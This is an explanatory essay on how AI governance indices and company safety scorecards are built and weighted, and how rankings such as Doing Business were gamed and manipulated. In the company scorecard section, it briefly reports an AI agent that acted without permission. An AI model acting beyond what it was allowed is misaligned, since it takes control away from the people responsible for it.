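A framework counts as having evidence of implementation if at least one government initiative is linked to it, and many of these initiatives are modest. Among the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. Only 22 had a monitoring and evaluation system. In the other 82, researchers found no system the government could use to check whether its rules were working.

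The 55 per cent figure could overstate how common working rules are, since a single workshop is enough to count. It could also be too low, because researchers counted only public evidence and so could miss regulators that publish little about their work. Adeleke and colleagues warn that differences in transparency between countries may influence the results.

Scores based on legal texts can also rise because of rules that don't yet apply. Researchers recorded 76 gains in enforceable protection since the first edition in 2024, 67 of them in developed economies. The EU's AI Act and related EU regulations account for 51 of the 76, because the researchers credited the Act to each of the 21 member states they assessed, across as many as ten topics. The EU has since delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so two-thirds of the recorded gains come largely from a law whose heaviest duties don't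 yet apply. The delay came after the data period ended, but it would not have lowered a score based on legal texts much, because the rules remain law with a later start date.

The indicators on governments' own conduct are the most revealing. Countries perform best on the policy topic of transparency, where 58 per cent have a framework, but only 18 per cent require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. On work, 72 countries have a framework for retraining people and 39 have one for protecting workers. These indicators measure activity, but they show which activities governments avoid, and a government can't easily dismiss them as a matter of definition.

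GIRAI can't yet show whether a country's overall score has improved, because its scoring rules changed between editions. It limits comparisons across editions to simpler facts, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is binding.

Adeleke and colleagues did not assess whether governance measures work, or how AI systems affect human rights, democratic governance or society. In a foreword to the 2026 report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI, describes the central question as whether promised protections reach the people most exposed to harm, but the scores do not measure this. The report also cites a 46 per cent rise in recorded incidents in 2025 as a sign of growing risk. These incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and misuse, and do not affect a country's score.

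### Other country indices

The OECD (2026) launched the OECD.AI Index in February 2026 to assess how far its member countries have implemented its 2019 Recommendation on AI. Its 28 indicators are all specific to AI, so it avoids GIRAI's reliance on general statistics. The OECD groups them under its five recommendations to governments: investing in research, fostering an inclusive environment for AI, shaping governance and policy, preparing workers and cooperating internationally.

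The OECD had planned a wider index. According to *AI Index*, an earlier OECD project page, policymakers needed to assess "trustworthiness and benefit to people and planet" as well as innovation. The finished index follows the recommendations to governments, and none of its five components covers benefits or harms that people have experienced. The OECD says that the index is not a country ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and that year-to-year changes need careful interpretation.

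The AGILE Index, from a team in Beijing led by the AI researcher Yi Zeng, scored 40 countries in 2025 with 43 indicators. These include each country's exposure to AI risk as well as its policies, research and governance practices. Exposure is closer to harm than most of what these indices measure, but it is hard to judge governance from it. A country may be heavily exposed because its rules are poor or because its people use a lot of AI.

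Two well-known indices measure readiness for AI. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, scores how prepared governments are to use AI in the public sector. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores how prepared countries are to adopt AI, based on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, economic integration and regulation. A government could score well on readiness and still use AI to deny people benefits they are owed.

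The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, ranks 80 countries in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) by how closely their AI policies and practices match democratic values. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom rank highest.

| Index | What it scores | Steps of the results chain | Closest it comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
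| GIRAI (2026) | AI rules, initiatives, civil society and national conditions in 135 countries | Activities and outputs, plus background conditions | A count of unacceptable systems used by governments |
| OECD.AI Index (2026) | How far OECD members follow recommendations to governments | Inputs, activities and outputs | No component on harm |
| AGILE Index (2025) | AI development and governance in 40 countries | Inputs, activities and outputs, plus background conditions | Exposure to AI risk |
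| Oxford Insights | Governments' readiness to use AI | Mostly inputs | Outside its subject |
| IMF | Countries' preparedness to adopt AI | Mostly inputs and background conditions | Outside its subject |
| CAIDP (2025) | Policies and practices in 80 countries | Activities and outputs | Government practices that conflict with democratic values |
| Future of Life Institute (2026) | Safety practices of nine AI companies | Activities and outputs, plus test results | A record of serious incidents |

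None of the country indices is built around injuries, fraud losses or wrongful refusals, partly because comparable figures don't exist for 40 countries, let alone 135. Another reason is that the makers wanted to know what governments were doing about AI, which was a sensible place to start in such a young field.

South Korea is in the top five for democratic values but 37th in GIRAI. It is also second in the G20 for the number of AI-related laws passed from 2016 to 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*, which tracks trends in AI research, investment and adoption. All three results could be fair because they measure different things, but none of them is evidence that Koreans suffer less harm from AI than other people do.

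### Company scorecards

Company scorecards cover the developers of the most capable AI systems, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The most comprehensive is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute's staff had collected up to 3 June. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

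Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest marks were for "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

The institute says its "Current Harms" domain covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments. Four of the domain's nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Three cover watermarks, user privacy and the protection of safeguards against tampering. The other two, which are new, cover military work and the company's record of major safety incidents. In the results chain, a benchmark score is closer to an output than an outcome, because it measures a product before it affects anyone.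 One panellist said the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the true scope of that harm.

Of all the indicators in these indices, the incident indicator comes closest to measuring harm as an outcome. It covers publicly reported cases in which serious harm occurred or could have, and how the company responded. It clearly influenced the grades. Panellists failed xAI in this domain after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. They also considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' suicides, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Alibaba Cloud got credit for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission.

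However, the panel judged the incident record as a collection of cases, and nobody calculated a rate. A chatbot with a billion users can appear in more lawsuits than one with ten million, even if each conversation with it is safer. Many of the cases are also allegations that no court has decided. If a panellist weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall grade, or about 2 per cent.

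Sometimes even the company may not know what its system did. The institute's report describes a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. When asked about Anthropic's possible role, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Public documents could not settle whether that strike belongs in Anthropic's record.

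Most of the other evidence comes from the companies. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey. xAI, which had answered for every previous edition, did not. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators are also open to dispute. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company that rejects this call for considered reasons gets no credit on that indicator, whatever its safety record.

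### Have companies kept their promises?

Scorecards can also check whether companies keep voluntary commitments. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the index had published one. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had not, though panellists gave them a little credit for signing relevant commitments.

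The five leading companies do well on a simple count of published frameworks, and several published fuller versions in the past year, but the contents are less reassuring. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if its models became too dangerous and its safeguards fell short, but it now promises to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The institute finds that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its pledge to pause, and that Meta has weakened its own. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

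The number of frameworks didn't fall while this happened, so anyone following only the count would have concluded that voluntary governance was holding steady or getting stronger. The institute's panel noticed the change because it read the documents and compared them with earlier versions. This takes much more labour than counting and requires judgement that critics can dispute, but there may be no easier way to assess commitments of this kind.

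The index also grades the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies separately from their treatment of employees who raise concerns. Panellists found that practice did not match policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. The gap was widest at Meta, which scored reasonably well on policy but had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. In this case, the quality of a policy, an activity indicator, was a poor proxy for how companies treated their employees.

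### The case for these indices

The makers of these indices mostly don't claim to measure harm, and defend their work on other grounds, such as visibility. According to the GIRAI team, debate about AI governance has relied on evidence from Europe and North America, while data from Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East were fragmentary or missing. The team has now published evidence on 135 countries that anyone can use. An official writing rules for buying AI systems can find the 15 countries, including Brazil, that have both a policy and a programme for this. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, writes in his foreword that the value of the index is "not just comparison but also visibility".

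Indices also make it possible to compare countries. GIRAI shows that nearly one country in five requires the government to publish a list of its algorithms, which answers a minister who objects that nobody does. Finding this out required asking the same question of every country, and the answer would be useful even if the overall score were meaningless.

The makers also hope to create pressure to implement rules. Dhar argues that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn commitments into protection may fade, and that an index which only counted frameworks would make this worse. The GIRAI team took this danger seriously, and in the second edition they expanded the scoring of initiatives and began recording whether documents have budgets, responsible bodies and monitoring. That work produced the finding about implementation in 55 per cent of cases, which campaigners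 can now quote to their governments.

There is less evidence that pressure from rankings changes behaviour. Governments do notice their rankings. South Korea's science ministry publicised the country's G20 position on AI legislation in April 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But deadlines under American and European law were approaching, and they may explain the new framework better than Meta's letter grade in the index does.

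GIRAI currently gives a government half a point out of 22 for writing monitoring into its AI law. It recommends that governments treat public registers, incident reporting and reviews of implementation as basic infrastructure for governing AI. If they did, a later edition could score countries partly on how AI affected people.

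## How much does a country's rank depend on weights and formulas?

GIRAI's 2026 edition ranks Norway first among 135 countries and jurisdictions, the United States 27th, China 42nd and South Africa 77th. The index combines 37 indicators in different units into one number, and there are several defensible ways to do that. With a different method, Norway would probably still have come first, but China or South Africa could have moved by about 30 places.

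### From measurements to a score

A percentage of low-carbon electricity plus the points for a children's rights law is a meaningless sum. The makers of a composite index therefore begin by rescaling every indicator, often with the min-max formula:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 100. If a lower value is better, as with GIRAI's peace indicator, the result is subtracted from 100.

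A min-max score depends on the minimum and maximum chosen. GIRAI uses fixed limits of 0 and 22 points for its policy topics. For statistics from other datasets, it uses the lowest and highest values among the countries, so one country's score depends on how the others do. Suppose shares of low-carbon electricity run from 0 to 80 per cent. A country at 40 per cent scores 50. If the leader then reaches 100 per cent, the first country's score drops to 40 although its own share has not changed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in 2008, warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores. It adds that the formula stretches indicators on which countries barely differ, so small differences count for more.

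The makers then give each score a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combine the scores. For three scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the two common formulas are:

arithmetic mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃

GIRAI takes a weighted arithmetic mean of three pillars: AI policy (60 per cent), civil society engagement (10 per cent) and enabling conditions (30 per cent). In an invented example, country A scores 80, 20 and 50 on these pillars, and country B scores 50, 80 and 70.

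| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, GIRAI's weights | 65 | 59 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 50 | 66.7 |
| Geometric mean, GIRAI's weights | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 43.1 | 65.4 |

Country A leads with GIRAI's weights, and B leads comfortably with equal weights. If the other two pillars keep their ratio of one to three, the countries tie when policy has a weight of exactly 50 per cent. A leads when the weight is higher and B when it is lower, so two people who agree on the facts about both countries will rank them differently if one gives policy 55 per cent and the other gives it 45.

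The geometric mean is lower when a country's scores are uneven, which is why A's lead shrinks from 6 points to 2.5. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so if A had no civil society engagement, its geometric score would be 0, while its arithmetic score would be 63.

### Weights are exchange rates

According to JRC's handbook, the weights in both formulas set how much of one good can make up for the lack of another. With GIRAI's weights, one point on policy makes up for the loss of two points on enabling conditions or six on civil society engagement. Most people instead read a weight as a statement of importance.

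If a government shut down the groups that monitor its AI systems and its civil society score fell from 60 to 0, the country would lose 6 points overall. It could regain them by raising its policy score by 10 points, which takes little more than one extra training programme on each of the 17 policy topics.

With a geometric mean, the value of a point on one indicator relative to another depends on the country's current scores. In country A, which scores low on civil society engagement, one more point of engagement would be worth two-thirds of a policy point. In country B, which scores high, it would be worth about a tenth. With an arithmetic mean, it would be worth a sixth in both countries. A geometric mean therefore gives a government more reason to work on its weakest area, as the handbook notes.

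GIRAI's structure also creates weights that nobody chose directly. The index has five equally weighted dimensions, and its makers split each pillar's share of a dimension equally among the indicators in it. The inclusion dimension has three policy topics (gender equality, children's rights, and cultural and linguistic diversity), so each is worth 4 per cent of the total score (60 ÷ 5 ÷ 3). The ethics dimension has four, so human oversight of AI is worth 3 per cent. Safety and security is also worth 3 per cent, the same as a country's share of low-carbon electricity. A committee on AI governance would probably not have given those two equal weights if asked directly.

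### How GIRAI chose its weights

According to Adeleke and colleagues, members of GIRAI's core team set the weights for the first edition by dividing 100 points among the pillars, considering each pillar's relevance to responsible AI and to policy, and the quality of its data. Government frameworks and actions received 80 per cent of the weight, and the work of companies, universities and civil society received 20. For the second edition, the team made the background statistics a separate pillar instead of using them to adjust the other scores, and adapted the weights to the new structure after internal discussion.

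Dividing up points like this is an established method called budget allocation. JRC's handbook considers it workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, and this index has only three pillars. But the people who built the index are a narrow group to decide what matters most, and they based the weights on convenience as well as importance. Civil society gets 10 per cent partly because data on it vary in quality between countries. The handbook warns that weights of this kind can favour whatever is easy to measure.

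The GIRAI team's main assumption is that government policy is the primary driver of responsible AI, with civil society and general conditions in support. This may well be true, but GIRAI can't be used to test it because it doesn't measure outcomes. Equal weights wouldn't be neutral either, because they would count civil society engagement as much as all of a country's AI laws put together. According to the handbook, "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever method the makers use.

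### What the audit found

GIRAI's makers had the index audited with a tool from the JRC and published the results. The auditors recalculated the ranking with 47 alternative models. Of these, 42 combined one of seven ways of rescaling scores with one of three sets of weights (GIRAI's own, equal or random) and one of two types of mean. The other five used only the order of the countries' scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

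Under the linear models, which preserve the relative distances between countries when rescaling, 32.6 per cent of countries moved by five places or fewer and 65.2 per cent by ten or fewer. The ranking is most stable at the top and bottom.

| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
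| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

The published method puts China near the best rank in its range and South Africa near its worst. This is probably because the method gives heavy weight to policy, which helps a country with many AI rules and hurts one whose strengths lie in its civil society or institutions. The two countries' ranges overlap, so a different but reasonable method might remove the 35-place gap between them. The ranges for China and the United States do not overlap.

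These ranges understate the uncertainty. They come from 15 models that all use the arithmetic mean, even though the geometric mean moved countries the most, and the auditors removed each country's highest and lowest rank before reporting the ranges. When the auditors tested the geometric mean, they added 50 to every pillar score before multiplying and subtracted 50 afterwards, because so many countries have zeros. This considerably weakens the effect of using the geometric mean. With no civil society engagement, Country A would score about 59 under this version, compared with 0 under the plain one.

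The rescaling method made little difference to the ranking as long as the auditors kept the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights made much more difference, especially when the auditors replaced GIRAI's weights with equal ones. Dropping a single indicator hardly mattered. Leaving out low-carbon electricity, the most influential indicator, moved countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place each if that total covers all 135 countries. Removing electricity from the index would therefore change the ranking much less than changing the weight given to civil society.

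Missing data also affect a few ranks. Palestine lacked figures for 8 of the 15 background statistics, and the index's makers filled the gaps mainly with averages from similar countries. When the auditors used zeros instead, Palestine's rank changed by at least ten places, though zero is an extreme guess.

Adeleke and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of the ranks "should not be perceived as a weakness of the index". They think it shows the need for better data on civil society, which would let them give that pillar more weight in future. They also defend the arithmetic mean. AI governance is new, they say, and most countries have done something in one area and nothing in another, so a formula that penalizes gaps would give little information about countries at an early stage.

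The point about the mean is reasonable, because a geometric mean without the adjustment would give many countries a score of zero and hide real differences between them. Calling equal weights a stress test is also fair, since few people would defend them. But the point about data implies that a country's current rank depends partly on which facts were easy to collect. The audit describes the effects as important for "a few countries", but a third of countries move by more than ten places under the milder models. Readers can trust that Norway governs AI more actively than South Sudan, but the difference between 42nd and 52nd is weak evidence of a difference in governance.

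### Mashup indices and the price of a year of life

Development economists had this argument long before anyone scored AI governance. Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research department, coined the term "mashup index" for indices like GIRAI. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) defines it as a composite index whose makers get little or no guidance from theory or established practice, and can choose almost any components and weights for which data exist. Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a composite, but its weights are mostly market prices. There are no market prices for weighting human oversight against low-carbon electricity.

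His main example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the calculation for Benin. Life expectancy there is 60.8 years on a scale from 20 to 85, so the health score is (60.8 − 20) ÷ 65, or 0.628. The education score is 0.396 and the income score is 0.550. The income score uses logarithms because an extra dollar does less for people who are already rich. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, 0.515. An arithmetic mean would give 0.525.

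UNDP switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score in one area could no longer make up fully for a low score in another. But any index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if people lived a year less. Under the current formula, that price is:

income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

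Here ln is the natural logarithm and $100 is the lowest income on the scale. For Benin, the price of a year of life is about $340, or 9 per cent of annual income per person. With an arithmetic mean and the same scales, the price would be about 10 per cent of income in every country. With the geometric mean, it falls towards zero as a country's income approaches $100.

In 2010 Zimbabwe was very close to the bottom. Ravallion (2011) calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the new formula valued an extra year of life there at $0.51, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. A Zimbabwean policy that raised income by 52 cents a person and cut average life expectancy by a year would have counted as progress. UNDP had changed the mean to fix a different problem, and its reports did not discuss this side effect.

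Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that these prices are not "values" of anything. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and that societies may also value other things. In his view, the large differences in trade-offs show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also calculated that the new formula made little difference to the overall picture. Sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3 per cent of the world's, and would have been 64.1 per cent with the old formula.

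Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that this defence was inconsistent, because UNDP had changed the formula out of dislike for the old trade-offs between health, education and income, and so could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant. He seems right. Even if an index isn't a complete theory of welfare, its users may want to know what it treats as equivalent. This also applies to GIRAI, which ranks countries as if six points of civil society engagement were equal to one point of policy, though its makers do not claim that they are morally equal.

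It proved harder to find a better formula. Ravallion proposed an alternative, building on work by the economist Satya Chakravarty, that puts a more plausible value on longevity. Its results correlate with the official HDI at 0.98, yet New Zealand falls from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rises from 38th to 3rd. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, also finds that the alternative has more sensible trade-offs, but that the official HDI produces more sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the methods mostly rank countries similarly, and that where they differ, the official version arguably fits the index's purpose better. People can judge whether an HDI ranking is sensible because they already have some idea of which countries are healthy, educated and prosperous. Almost nobody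 has an independent idea of which countries govern AI well, so an absurd ranking would be harder to spot.

High correlations can also hide differences that matter. The World Bank allocates cheap loans using a composite score of countries' policies and institutions that puts a heavy weight on governance. Ravallion compared this score with an equally weighted version and found a correlation of 0.96. But the loan formula magnifies small differences in the score. Of 77 eligible countries, 16 would get at least 20 per cent more money because of the extra weight on governance, and 15 would get at least 20 per cent less. If a donor tied money to an AI governance index, weights that staff set by sharing out 100 points could have similar effects.

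Ravallion suggests that an index's makers could derive weights from the outcomes they care about. For a ranking of business regulation, for example, they could estimate how much each component affects investment and weight it accordingly. This would be the best way to set GIRAI's weights too, but it requires comparable figures on harm from AI, which don't yet exist.

### A dashboard instead of a score

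The alternative to a single index is a dashboard, which shows several indicators without combining them. The handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who think a single figure can capture something real and wins attention from the media and politicians, and "non-aggregators", who object that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook doesn't take sides, but recommends that the makers of an index disclose every step and test how much their choices affect the results.

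The HDI is a good example for those who favour combining indicators into one index. Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its message that development is much more than economic growth. A table of twenty statistics would hardly have spread that message as far. Ravallion accepts that the index made many people take health and schooling more seriously. He is less sure that governments learn much from a low rank, and suspects that comparisons of a single well-defined figure, such as infant mortality, have had more influence.

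A total can also hide which problems a government needs to fix. In the example, Country B's 59 comes from weak rules and an active civil society, but strong rules and an inactive civil society could produce the same score, and the remedies would be different. Ravallion makes the same point about poverty. One district may have low incomes and good clinics, and another decent incomes and no clinics. Officials who see only a combined poverty score can't tell which needs cash and which needs a clinic.

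The United Nations is having this argument about GDP. In May 2025, the Secretary-General appointed an expert group to recommend a limited set of "country-owned, universally applicable indicators" to complement it, according to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026). The group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), and Mexico has already matched 21 of them to its own statistics. The United Nations reports that opinion is still split, with some wanting no headline number, others a few headline measures, and others a single composite index.

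The case for a dashboard is stronger for AI governance than it was for human development, because GIRAI's most useful findings concern single indicators and so don't depend on weights. But a dashboard would also require judgement. The SDG indicators are a dashboard with no official total, and governments still fought over which indicators to include. Readers who see 38 figures will also calculate their own totals, or look only at the figures they like.

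An index can keep some of the attention that a total score attracts without implying false precision. Ravallion favours putting countries in broad groups instead of giving them exact ranks, and letting readers set the weights on a website, as the OECD's Better Life Index does. GIRAI's makers publish their data and the script that calculates the scores, so a campaigner who thinks civil society deserves 30 per cent of the weight can recalculate each country's rank.

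## What happens when a score becomes a target?

GIRAI's makers want governments to compete over their scores. But a score that measures something well may become a poor measure once governments try to raise it. Two academics described this problem in the 1970s.

### Two laws from the 1970s

Central banks noticed that growth in the money supply moved with spending and prices, so they set targets for money growth, and the relationship then broke down. In a 1975 paper quoted by Takeda and Ueda, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened the relationship anyway, but according to *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the breakdown was worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

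Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed a broader law at about the same time. The more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are useful because they show different kinds of failure.

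In some cases, people shift their effort to whatever the score measures. A Soviet nail factory made the largest nails it could when planners set its target by weight, and the smallest when they counted nails. In other cases, people alter the data. Some American police departments, judged on the share of crimes they solved, didn't record a complaint until they had solved the crime.

A measure can also stop tracking the goal even when every figure is accurate. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, schools paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The children answered those questions correctly, but their scores no longer showed how much they had learned.

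These problems need different remedies. An auditor could find the missing police complaints but would find nothing wrong with the nail factory's books.

### What Doing Business scored

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report had all these kinds of problems. From 2003, its staff scored how easily a small or medium-sized domestic company could do things such as register, get a construction permit, borrow and pay taxes. They asked how the rules would affect a standard hypothetical company in one or two of a country's main cities. By the 2020 edition, the report covered 190 economies and combined ten areas into one "ease of doing business" score and rank.

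The Bank ranked countries to influence them. A 2005 staff paper argued that a single rank creates pressure for reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In 2012, President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018.

Governments worked on what the Bank measured. China drew up city-wide reform plans for Beijing and Shanghai, the two cities that counted toward its score. Bank staff wrote memos advising governments on how to score better. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed ten of these memos in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* and found that they rarely drew on any source other than Doing Business. In one country, officials streamlined construction permits, but businesses said they still had to meet an official at the end of the process who expected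 a bribe.

### How the figures were changed

In October 2017, World Bank staff finished the 2018 edition of *Doing Business* with China in 85th place, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but similar countries' scores had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments, including China's, for more capital. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes what happened next.

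Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's. It would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered scoring China on the better of its two cities instead of a weighted average, but this would have raised other countries too. Finally, a small group looked for figures open to reasonable dispute and changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans. China's score rose by nearly one point, which returned it to 78th place, its rank the year before.

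A change of less than one point out of 100 could move China seven places because countries were closely bunched in that part of the ranking. Such a small change also made the manipulation hard to spot, because each changed figure was defensible on its own.

In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business index, the changes affected the list of most improved countries. Jordan was first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was by then a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. They checked Jordan's data, found them correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the index scored. Staff also changed a figure for the United Arab Emirates, which had a tax system similar to Saudi Arabia's, but its rank stayed the same.

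Azerbaijan lost credit for reforms in three areas and dropped off the list. Djankov suspected its government of improperly influencing the local contributors who supplied the data. An internal check had confirmed most of the reforms, but Djankov maintained that it was right to leave them out.

Some of those involved dispute the findings. Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally" with the account of her role in a statement published by the IMF (2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reports in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the IMF's board said its review of the allegations "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. Djankov denied having any role in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not believe him. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered the changes.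 These disputes are mostly about who was responsible, since the Bank's own earlier reviews had already found irregularities in both editions.

Outsiders had doubted the index earlier. In January 2018, the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told a newspaper that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to hurt Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought the alleged conspiracy was probably not credible, but they didn't find the index's numbers credible either.

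Staff did not report the changes to China's data internally until June 2020, more than two and a half years after they were made. Many told the investigators that they had feared retaliation, and the index had few written rules that they could accuse anyone of breaking. The Bank paused the next edition and ordered reviews, then ended the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

### The design of B-READY

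The World Bank replaced *Doing Business* with Business Ready (B-READY), which separately scores a country's rules, its public services and how efficiently companies can operate under both. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and covers ten topics, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade. Experts answer questionnaires about the rules and services, while the efficiency scores come from surveys of companies, according to the Bank's *General Methodology*. B-READY's scores also reflect the interests of workers, consumers and the environment, whereas *Doing Business* mostly rewarded anything that saved companies time or money.

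This makes it harder for a government to improve all its scores just by rewriting a law. The World Bank's *B-READY 2025 report*, which covers 101 economies, found that countries are better at passing rules than at providing the services that go with them, a difference that a single total would hide.

Governments still compare themselves with one another. The Embassy of Rwanda's *What Effective Delivery Looks Like in the Data* advertises that the country ranks first in Africa for its rules and 12th in the world for operational efficiency. Competition over efficiency may do some good if the survey answers are honest, because a government then has to make life easier for companies.

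### Evidence that rankings change policy

Critics of *Doing Business* have to explain why so many governments responded to it. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studied the response in several ways.

The researchers first used data on 134 countries to compare the rules for starting a business before and after 2006, when the Bank began to rank all countries. They controlled for national income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and the previous year's figures. After the rankings began, the cost of starting a business was about 11 per cent lower than expected, and the time required was about 8 per cent lower. But costs and delays were already falling. When the researchers allowed for that trend, the estimated effects shrank to about 5 per cent for costs and 2 per cent for the number of procedures, and neither was statistically significant by the usual test.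 The estimates for days and for the capital a new company must pay in were even less certain.

The yearly effects could still add up, because each year's rules start from the previous year's. If the estimates are right, costs would eventually be about 15 per cent lower and there would be about 9 per cent fewer procedures. The test is also hard to pass, because the Bank had published the underlying data for several years before it ranked everyone.

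More than 50 countries set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Each reform moved them up by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere. The larger gain per reform suggests that the committees chose reforms partly for their effect on the rank. Governments keener on reform may have been more likely to set up committees, so the committees may not have caused the whole difference.

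The researchers also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All of them read the same economic facts about an unnamed country, based on India. One group learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third got no rank. On a seven-point scale, the first group was about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than the second. The first group did not differ significantly from the group with no rank, so the gap came mostly from the harm done by the low rank. If investors behave the same way in practice, ministers were right to worry about a low rank.

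The effect also appears outside business rules. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the United States included them in its annual report on the subject, and when it put them on a watch list. But the United States can withhold some aid from the countries it rates lowest, which no AI index can do.

### Did only the paperwork change?

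Bank staff recorded 2,960 positive reforms in 184 economies in the decade up to the 2020 edition. The Bank's evaluators then looked at whether businesses and workers were better off in countries that had risen in the ranking.

| Country | Rank, 2010 edition | Rank, 2020 edition | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Growth and job creation slowed |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors said they had not felt the benefits |
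| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | It ranked 4th for access to credit, but only 12 per cent of firms had bank finance for investment |
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Its rank for construction permits rose from 182nd to 26th, but companies reported more of some obstacles |

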